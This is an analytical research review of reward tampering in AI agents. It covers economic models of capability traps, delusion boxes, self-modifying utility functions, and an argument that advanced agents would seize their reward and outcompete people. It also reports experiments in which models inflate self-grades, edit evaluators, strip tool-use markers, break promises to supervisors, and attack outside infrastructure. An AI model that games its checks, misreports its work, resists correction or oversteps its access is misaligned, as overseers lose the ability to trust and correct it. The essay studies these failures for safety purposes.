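When the budget doubles from 20 to 40 units, the principal ends up with what an honest agent would have produced with 10. The reported score more than triples over the same range, so a developer who watched only the score would keep increasing the budget.

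The agent may also get better at its work. If each unit of effort produces A times as much quality as before, the principal's benefit above the threshold is 6A²/τ. If the agent becomes twice as good at its work, the principal is therefore worse off only if the agent also becomes more than four times as good at tampering. The square comes from the production function chosen here, but in any version of the model the effect on the principal depends on how much the agent improves at each.

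In some settings, an agent's ability to tamper could well improve faster than its work. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses an incentive analysis to argue that more training can make an agent better at evading an imperfect monitor, and so less safe. But this doesn't establish that tampering improves faster than the work.

Pinter's model of a whole economy has a similar condition. Installing more computing capacity lowers output only if firms' AI agents divert more than all of the added capacity to unauthorised tasks. This can't happen while the risk of an economy-wide loss stays constant, because some of each new unit always goes to useful work. It can happen when diversion raises that risk and so weakens the restraint that market prices provide.

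### When tampering comes in one piece

A trap can also occur without a rise in τ. Suppose the agent can tamper only once, by spending 10 units to add 5 points to its score. The average return is still 0.5 per unit, but spending less than 10 units adds nothing. The agent starts to tamper when its budget reaches about 25.3, and its work drops at once from 25.3 units to 15.3. The principal's benefit falls from 13.5 to 10.5 and doesn't return to 13.5 until the budget reaches 35.3.

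This is probably what Wang and Huang mean by a sufficiently sharp transition, although they don't define the term. A developer who kept increasing capability through this dip would eventually be better off, whereas one who did so with a steadily rising τ would only lose more. The developer couldn't tell which case applied just from seeing the benefit fall.

### A fall without any tampering

The principal's benefit can also fall if evaluation gets worse as agents improve, which assumption C1 allows, even if no agent tampers. In the earlier calculation where a narrower score put more weight on each dimension it covered, the principal lost 10.6% of the best attainable benefit at 50% coverage and 44.5% at 10%. The budget would have to grow to 2.6 times its original size to make up for that fall in coverage. If it only doubled, the principal would be about 12% worse off than at 50% coverage with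 the original budget.

Even a completely fixed objective can produce the same pattern. Marklund and colleagues find that a suitably limited agent is valuable. Together with their catastrophe result, this implies that the benefit rises with capability and then falls, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their proof of catastrophe assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

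Their example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Changing the simulator is tampering, but the theorem does not distinguish it from other ways to get a high reward.

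There is some experimental evidence that the principal's benefit can fall as capability rises, even under a fixed objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* varied capability in four ways, including model size and training length, and more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar finding by Khalaf and colleagues that using a proxy reward to choose more aggressively among a model's outputs could keep raising the proxy reward after the true reward had begun to decline. A fall in the principal's benefit, like a sudden change in behaviour, is therefore not enough to show tampering.

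### What the agent does after it has secured its score

Tampering can help the principal in the variant where the agent spends 4 units to lock its score at 20. If the agent has a budget of 100 units, the principal gets 27.7 with tampering and 26.8 without it, because the agent divides its remaining 96 units evenly once the score is locked.

In the same variant, when the budget rises just above 4 units, the agent spends almost all of it on the lock, and the principal's benefit drops from 5.4 to nearly zero. The benefit recovers to 5.4 at a budget of about 7.6, and above 40 the principal is better off with the tampering than without it.

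That good outcome depends on two unreliable assumptions: that the agent loses nothing by exerting effort, and that any motivation that doesn't come from the score comes from the principal's aims.

The first factor is the penalty for effort. Training might penalise long answers or heavy use of computing time. If each unit of effort reduces the agent's payoff by 0.125, an honest agent stops after 80 units of work and the principal gets 24. Once the score is locked, the agent has less reason to continue and stops after 32 units, which gives the principal 16. The agent prefers this because it has secured most of its reward with 4 units of effort.

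The result is worse if the agent has aims of its own. Suppose half of its motivation comes from the score and the other half from an activity that is worthless to the principal. An honest agent with 100 units still puts 50 into correctness, and the principal gets 14.1. Once the score is locked, the agent has no reason to work on correctness, so it puts all the remaining 96 units into the other activity and the principal gets nothing.

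False scores also lead people to make bad decisions. In the version with τ fixed at 0.5, the principal's benefit stayed at 12 because the principal read the score but did not act on it. Suppose instead that the principal stops reviewing the agent's code once the score reaches 12, and that the faults a reviewer would have caught reduce the principal's benefit by 5. The score reaches 12 at a budget of 28, when honest correctness is worth only 8. The principal's benefit then falls from 12 to 7, even though the agent's work hasn't changed and tampering is no more productive than before. I expect this to be the most common form of the trap in practice, since developers use scores to decide how much to trust a system.

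### What the principal can do about it

The conjecture holds both the evaluation and the principal's behaviour fixed. But a principal who notices the problem can weaken the reward, limit the agent's capability or improve the evaluation.

Halving the reward per reported point halves the value of tampering to the agent but reduces its incentive to work honestly by less than half. In the coding example with τ fixed at 0.5, this raises the threshold from 20 to 52. At a budget of 52, the agent puts 36 units into correctness and 16 into readability, and the principal gets 20 instead of 12. Contract theory likewise advises weakening incentives when the agent can falsify results.

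However, the example exaggerates the case for weak rewards. By the same reasoning, the principal should abolish the reward, since this agent would then spend its whole budget as the principal wanted. For the agent with a worthless activity of its own, halving the reward raises the threshold from 8 to 20 but never helps the principal. The benefit is lower at every budget below 20, because the agent cares less about correctness, and above 20 it stays at 4 under either reward. So a higher threshold is a poor measure of success on its own.

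Limiting capability works in principle. With τ rising as in the table, a principal who could see the real benefit would stop at a budget of 20. Marklund and colleagues mention that developers already limit capability by keeping the trained model close to its starting point and by ending training early. Their theorem shows that a good stopping point exists under its conditions, but a developer would still have to find it, and the reported score does not indicate where it is.

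A firm may also have little reason to stop expanding its AI capacity on its own. In Pinter's model, each firm ignores how its own capacity affects the risk that all firms share, so a small coordinated cut can raise welfare even though no single firm would choose to cut. With two industries, expanding capacity can raise welfare instead. In one of Pinter's examples, more AI capacity among device makers makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the software firms' agents back to useful work. Total diversion falls, and people are better off.

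The principal may still be right to use the agent after the benefit has fallen from its peak. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a somewhat misaligned but very capable agent can be worth delegating to if it has access to better opportunities than the principal. In the table, the agent with a budget of 40 still provides a benefit of 8.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the principal could get without the agent and on harms that the example leaves out.

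Wang and Huang say that the trap occurs when the evaluation "has not been upgraded" to withstand the more capable agent. In the coding example, the agent stays honest as long as τ is no more than √(5/B). A developer who quadruples the budget must therefore halve τ, the effect of a unit of tampering, to keep the agent honest. At a budget of 40, reducing τ from 0.71 to 0.35 would be just enough to restore honest work and double the principal's benefit from 8.5 to 17. The conjecture therefore predicts what happens if evaluation falls behind, but it gives no reason to think that evaluation must fall behind.

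Stronger oversight can have side effects. Pinter finds that extra verification by every firm does not necessarily raise welfare, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can work better. Gans and Holden find that stronger audits deter some agents but lead those that still misbehave to conceal more. The auditor can then catch a smaller share of those agents, and their concealment can harm other people.

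Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had got the answers. OpenAI's grader did not check this. Stopping earned nothing, and a disqualified agent could lose only its credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse for the agent than giving up. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, which reduces the gain from a violation without relying on evidence that the agent might erase.

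### The comparison with Bostrom's treacherous turn

Wang and Huang present their conjectures as the first economic formalisation of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and cooperates better as it becomes smarter, so its developers conclude that smarter systems are safer. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its own aims without warning.

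In the best-known version, the AI cooperates as a strategy. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, an AI that revealed conflicting aims early would expect people to modify it or shut it down, so it does better to appear aligned until they can no longer intervene. Such an AI needs beliefs about how people will respond and a reason to care about the future. Wang and Huang's agent has neither, since it divides a single budget once and the principal never reacts. It is honest at a budget of 19 because tampering isn't worthwhile at that budget, regardless of what it might gain later.

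They argue that a turn doesn't require any of this. The agent's objective stays the same, and its behaviour changes because the relative returns to work and manipulation change as its budget grows. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a summary of the idea, gives a similar explanation, in which a weak agent gains most from cooperation and trade but can gain more by other means past a certain level of capability.

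Bostrom also gives them some support, since he warns against interpreting the strategic version too narrowly. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It need not have been pretending before that. The fixed-score variant has the same structure, because the agent uses the lock as soon as it can. The version with a constant τ is less similar, because manipulation is always available and begins gradually. An agent with 21 units puts only one of them into tampering.

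The two kinds of agent need different tests. A developer could offer Wang and Huang's agent an unusually easy way to tamper while its budget is still small. Raising τ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold from 20 to 5, so an agent with 10 units would tamper and reveal its willingness to do so. Bostrom's strategic agent might recognise the offer as a test and decline it, in which case its good behaviour would be misleading. Wang and Huang's model therefore shows behaviour changing with capability, but leaves out the deception that makes the strategic agent so hard to detect.

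An incentive to make a treacherous turn also doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to induce one by reinforcement learning in simple environments, with rewards that favoured a turn and a signal or second agent acting as the observer. Ordinary training produced none, although the team could easily plant similar behaviour by corrupting the training data or having the agent imitate examples. Results from such simple environments are weak evidence about language models, which are trained on text about deception and can plan. But they do expose a gap in the economic argument, which relies on the agent finding and choosing whatever earns the most reward.

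## Whether an agent trained on a score has reason to change the scorer

In the repaired version of Wang and Huang's model, the agent tampers with its evaluation whenever that raises its objective, because the reported score is part of the objective. A real system might instead maximise an objective that gives it no reason to tamper, or training might not make it maximise anything. Researchers have worked on the mathematics of perfect maximisers for more than fifteen years, but experiments on what training produces came much later.

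### An agent that controls what it sees

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that replaces each of the agent's observations of the world with whatever the agent has programmed it to show. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out their argument. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step as part of its observation, so it gets the most reward by programming the box to show a reward of 1 every time.

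The agent may be unsure whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it could earn in that case without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which generously assumes that honest behaviour would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

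P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that could earn 0.8 honestly has to be 83% sure. If the box exists, the agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring, so it ends up using the box.

Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their next observation. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge. It values observations it considers improbable, and it would see few of these in a box that shows only what the agent programmed. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs.

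Using the delusion box is input tampering, and these agents have reason to do it because their objectives depend only on what they observe. Hibbard proposes basing the objective on the agent's model of the world instead. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs themselves. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film. An agent built this way would use its observations and past actions to infer the state of the world, including whether it had switched on a delusion box, and calculate utility from that state.

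But the designer has to specify what matters before the agent has learned its model. The specification might include names, descriptions and pictures of the people whose welfare counts, and it might match nothing in the model the agent learns. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works in general.

### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

More drastically, an agent could leave its observations alone and rewrite the utility function that evaluates them. Hibbard argued that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to do this would choose not to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this choice depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

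One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose good play is worth 0.6 per move under the original function. After the rewrite, the agent no longer has a reason to play chess well, and its play is worth only 0.1 per move under the original function. Each move counts 10% less than the one before, so a constant value of x per move adds up to 10x. The table applies these made-up numbers to the three kinds of agent in the paper.

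| Agent | Function it uses to value later moves | How it expects to play after a rewrite | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As well as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Badly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, after which every chess move is equally good to it. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to go on enjoying perfect utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its function because it doesn't realise that this will change how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its function unchanged.

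The realistic agent makes the same choice whatever the numbers are. Let u be its present utility function and π the behaviour that scores highest by u. A rewrite replaces π with another behaviour, π′. Because π is already the best by u, the agent can't gain from the switch, and it loses if π′ scores lower. It may still accept a harmless rewrite, such as one that produces the same moves with less computation. The argument fails if the agent judges π′ by a rewritten utility function, u′, because it can choose a u′ that gives every outcome the maximum score.

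Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that every optimal policy of a realistic agent, which foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goals, avoids harmful rewrites in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy avoids them, which is also true of the ignorant agent, which doesn't foresee the change in its behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would want to preserve its goals. The 2016 results imply that this holds only if the system is realistic in this sense.

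A realistic agent also preserves a badly written function and resists designers who try to correct it. If its designers want its goals to change as it learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function has reason to keep that function, but it may still tamper with the evidence the function relies on. The chess agent's utility function returns whatever reward arrives, so the agent could leave the function untouched and alter the chess program to report a win after every move.

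### Scoring the future by today's rule

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop the idea of judging by the present rule into a design called current-reward-function optimisation. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent at time 1 tries to maximise

R(S₂; θ₂) + R(S₃; θ₃) + …

S is the state of the world at each time, and θ is the setting of the scoring rule at that time. The agent can raise this sum by improving the state or by changing θ. In the alternative design, the agent uses the present rule throughout:

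R(S₂; θ₁) + R(S₃; θ₁) + …

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code.

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which incentives remain. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it makes a decision. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward, though such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive.

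For the ordinary agent, one chain is

action → next rule → next reward

Using the present rule removes the second arrow, because the next rule no longer affects the rewards that the agent is maximising now. But a longer chain remains:

action → next rule → next action → later state → reward

The next rule will guide the agent's next action, so the agent may want to control the rule to control its own later behaviour. An agent whose rule changes can work against itself. In the rocks-and-diamonds game described earlier, it might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then have to remove them. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI). One kind of agent accounts for it when planning, and another ignores it.

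| | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as if its later actions will follow | The rule in force at the time | Today's rule |
| In the game, where the rule wrongly rewards rocks at first | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Doesn't avoid the user, so receives the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Main advantage | Protects the rule from accidents | Lets people correct the rule |
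| Main cost | Resists correction | Does nothing to protect the rule |

The TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent. The TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its rule, much like the ignorant agent. In 2016 that indifference was a hazard because the agent might damage itself, but here it makes correction possible. The agent won't seek correction, though, because it is only indifferent to it.

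Both designs assume that the rule has no direct effect on the world and that each reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if other agents could read the rule, since an agent might then change its rule to convince them that it would cooperate. The TI-considering design also assumes that the rule carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the rule just to learn from the user's reaction.

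In the repaired coding example, an agent with a budget of 36 units spent 16 on tampering, and the principal's benefit was 12. If tampering meant altering the rule and the agent scored its plans by the current rule, it would gain nothing by tampering and would put all 36 units into work. The principal's benefit would rise to 16.1, and the capability threshold would disappear. If tampering meant faking the evidence, the fake would still score highly under the current rule, and nothing would improve.

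Telling a language model to plan in this way isn't enough to create the same incentive. If the model edits its tests and the training algorithm uses the resulting score, training reinforces the edit, whatever the model was trying to do. To avoid this, the developer would have to calculate the reward with a copy of the scoring rule that the model couldn't access.

### The argument that advanced agents will take over their reward

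An agent may also have to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent in this position would probably seize control of the reward.

In one thought experiment, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that perfectly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From experience, the agent can hypothesize either that the reward follows the number on the box or that it follows whatever number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the agent's past observations equally well. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

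The argument needs these premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap, whichever one is true.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably take control of its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why that is impossible.
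6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four premises imply that the agent runs the test and learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. The fifth implies that it finds a way to control this input. The agent then has an incentive to keep that control for as long as possible, and more energy and equipment always make it slightly more secure. People need those resources too, and the sixth premise implies that they lose the competition for them.

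A calculation shows why even an unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per day, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, and the test wastes a day's reward if the hypothesis is false. If it is true, the agent can earn 1 per day from then on. Over N days, the test is worthwhile if

0.01 × 0.3 × N > 0.99 × 0.7

This holds once N exceeds 231, so the conclusion depends heavily on a long planning horizon. An agent runs the test if it cares about the next thousand days, but not if it cares only about the current week.

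The first two premises mostly define what Cohen, Hutter and Osborne mean by an advanced agent. The third is hard to assess because nobody knows which explanations of reward a trained network would favour. The fourth could fail if the developer watches for such experiments and shuts down agents that attempt them. The fifth doesn't apply to a program that can only make legal chess moves, but it is more plausible for an agent with internet access and a general-purpose computer.

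The whole argument also assumes that the agent plans in order to maximise future reward. The agent doesn't need to rewrite its utility function, and a realistic agent whose present goal is to receive reward would behave the same way. But the argument doesn't show that training produces an agent with that goal.

### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained on a score often has no reason to change the scorer. His reason was that reward is a signal that changes a network, and the network doesn't have to adopt it as a goal. Many people at the time expected reinforcement learning to produce agents that wanted reward, almost by definition.

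A basic training algorithm called REINFORCE shows what Turner means. After each answer, it changes the model's parameters by

η · (r − b) · ∇ log p(answer)

Here r is the reward, b is the recent average reward, and η sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. The reward determines how far the parameters move and whether the answer becomes more or less likely. The formula doesn't require the model to know that r exists or want it to be high.

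Training reinforces only what the model does. If a coding model never edits its tests during training, it is never rewarded for doing so, however large the reward would have been. It may learn to write working code, or text that looks like working code, without ever forming the idea of a score. In experiments published in 1954, rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate themselves and even forgot to eat, which is why researchers call such behaviour wireheading. But the rats became addicted only after experiencing the stimulation. Most people know that some drugs would be intensely rewarding and still choose not to try them.

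A capable model that had acquired the goal of writing working code might deliberately avoid wireheading. If it reasoned like the realistic agent, it would predict that being rewarded for tampering would change its later behaviour, and it would judge that change by its current goal.

Turner's argument is strong against the claim that reward must become the goal. It is weaker as a prediction that models will leave their rewards alone, because training can involve a great many attempts. If a model edits its tests once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that it never does so in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it does so about ten times on average, and each success makes the next one more likely. (Training on honest successes may meanwhile make the edits rarer.)

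Another reply is that wanting to satisfy the grader is useful in almost every training environment, whereas a habit such as writing short functions is useful in only some. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect training to favour wanting to satisfy the grader for this reason. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 had internal representations that distinguished environments by how easily the model could exploit them. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A network doesn't have to represent its grader, but this one seems to have done so, and the representation seems to have helped it earn reward.

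The disagreement is partly about degree. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that OpenAI's model o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks it wants to solve the task only in certain kinds of coding context. The commenter thinks the evidence counts against pure reward optimisers, but still expects reinforcement learning to make sufficiently capable systems pursue, at least in part, whatever training selects for.

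### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting tested whether training finds a manipulation that is within easy reach. They began with a lemma about perfect maximisers. It assumes that

- rewards lie between 0 and 1
- one action always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the true state of the task
- honest actions produce an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1
- the manipulating action is always available.

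Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight on each step relative to the one before. An agent that manipulates at every step gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it acts honestly on the first step, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation is strictly better in every state and for every γ.

The lemma depends heavily on its assumptions that manipulation takes no effort or resources, never fails and is never penalized later, and that honest work can never earn the full score of 1. If honest work could earn 1, as when a program passes every test, the agent would have no strict preference for manipulation. The lemma also concerns optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal.

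To test what training does in practice, Africa and Ting used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to decide whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run used REINFORCE and lasted 500 rounds. There were three conditions:

- Control: the model did the task, and an outside measure set the reward.
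- Honest: the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade was its reward.

On summarisation, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. When Llama set its own reward, it largely abandoned the task. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Control. On sentiment, where the right answer is clearer, the gap between grades and accuracy under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, the gap was near zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic.

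Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so it didn't give up on the work in the same way. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as separate sources of reward that add up. But the grade alone determined the reward in their set-up, so honest work couldn't be a separate source. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and nothing in training penalised it for continuing to do so.

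These results are compatible with Turner's view. The grade was part of the model's output, so whenever the model happened to give itself a higher grade, REINFORCE made high grades more likely. The model didn't need to know that the grade was its reward. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce manipulation, but not that the models wanted reward. The setup also made manipulation far easier than it would be for an agent that had to find and alter a separate grader.

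### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

It is hard to tell a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do what its developer intends, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

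The researchers trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which presented invented facts about the grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information. Telling a model directly what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested. In one case, a model inferred that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

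The documents also had to set the grader against someone else. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred a style and that users, say, preferred the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

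A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100.

The method was tested on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the unit tests. On one style feature, the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

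Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

One evaluation tests honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool, which it needs to finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

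| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke the promise. A second evaluation, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

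The late checkpoint might simply have absorbed the documents better. The steadier results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because better absorption would magnify an existing preference for the grader while leaving evenly balanced pairs balanced. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The trend was uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main coding evaluations, and was observed in a single training run.

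The gap indicates λ, a model's reliance on the score, more directly than Wang and Huang's proposed comparison with and without evaluation. This is because changing what the model believes the score rewards comes closer to the quantity in their formula. But the gap's size also depends on how firmly the model believes the documents and whether it remembers them during the task, so it doesn't directly give a value for λ.

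A large gap also doesn't show that a model would tamper. A model that follows the grader might want to meet the grader's current standards, in which case it would gain nothing by changing them, like an agent that scores the future by today's rule. Or it might want the grader to report a high number, which would give it a reason to change the standards. Both kinds of model would produce the same gap, because the experiment changed the models' beliefs about the grader but gave them no chance to change the grader. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

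The o3 checkpoints also predate safety training, which might remove the tendency or only hide it. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning called this the biggest question and said the tendency was "definitely not completely undone".

Other models may not develop reward-seeking at all. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but the effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, which would fit Turner's view that the outcome depends on the details of training. But the method can also miss reward-seeking that is there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many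 times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could train a copy of Olmo to exploit its tests, as Redwood did with its two models, and see whether the same documents then produce a gap.

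## Tests of language models that can reach their own graders

A model that follows its grader's preferences may still not tamper with the grader. Several teams have tested this by giving models a way to obtain a score dishonestly and counting how often the models used it. The rates ranged from under 1% to 88%, probably in large part because the tests differed.

### An evaluator that the agent can edit

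*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its agents train classifiers to predict credit risk, categorize small images and judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive. Each agent works in a folder that contains both the program that trains its classifier and the program that calculates the classifier's score. The agent can inflate the score by editing the evaluation program, or by letting the training program read the test data, which is like seeing an exam beforehand.

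Atinafu and Cohen compared four access rules. They ran scripted attacks that tried both methods every time, and ordinary agents asked only to improve the score.

| Access rule | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary runs that cheated successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 100%, by reading the test data | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100%, by editing the evaluator | 50% |
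| Both protected | 0% | 0% |

When the evaluator is locked, the score comes from a clean copy of the evaluation program outside the agent's folder. No edit inside the folder can change that score, so the 0% in the second row follows from the design and isn't evidence that the agents stopped trying to edit the evaluator. According to the abstract, locking the evaluator eliminates attempts, but locking only prevents them from affecting the score.

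The lock increased the median running time of ordinary agents by 25% to 31%. Protecting both the evaluator and the test data added only about 2% for a control agent that edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that an active agent triggers.

The 50% rate of attempted tampering may reflect the design of the agents more than the behavior of the models. Atinafu and Cohen put each language model inside two agent programs, which contributed 120 runs each under every rule. The rate was 0.5 for both TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The rate would be exactly 0.5 if one program always edited the evaluator and the other never did. If every run were a coin toss, exactly 120 edits in 240 runs would occur only about 5% of the time, although the published figure may be rounded. Atinafu and Cohen don't give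 separate rates for the two programs, so the effect of the programs is unconfirmed. Without those rates, the 50% is a poor estimate of how likely a model is to tamper.

The definition of an attempt is also broad, covering any proposed change to the evaluation program. That would include a clumsy edit by a small model that had misunderstood its task. Some edits clearly affected the results, because reported scores rose well above the trusted ones wherever agents could change the evaluator.

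The ordinary agents never let the training program read the test data, under any rule. Doing so was the only way left to cheat when the evaluator was locked, and it worked every time in the scripted attacks. An agent that knew about the lock and compared the returns would have switched methods. These agents may not have known about the lock, but their behaviour looks more like a habit of editing whatever is in the folder than like the calculation in Wang and Huang's model.

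### An agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by changing its own code. The agent consists of a language model with fixed parameters and a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages.

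The agent could not change the procedure that maintained the archive and selected parents, but it could affect the evidence that some evaluations used. In a separate trial, the researchers asked the system to reduce hallucinations in which the agent falsely claims to have used a tool. The check relied on markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it used a tool. One version removed the markers, a form of input tampering that left the check with nothing to detect.

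The system gamed the check more often when it could see the checking functions. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference is evidence that access has an effect. In the repaired model, seeing the functions makes tampering easier and so lowers the capability threshold without making the agent any better at its work. A single case study gives little idea of how large the effect is.

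### What a model learns from cheating in training

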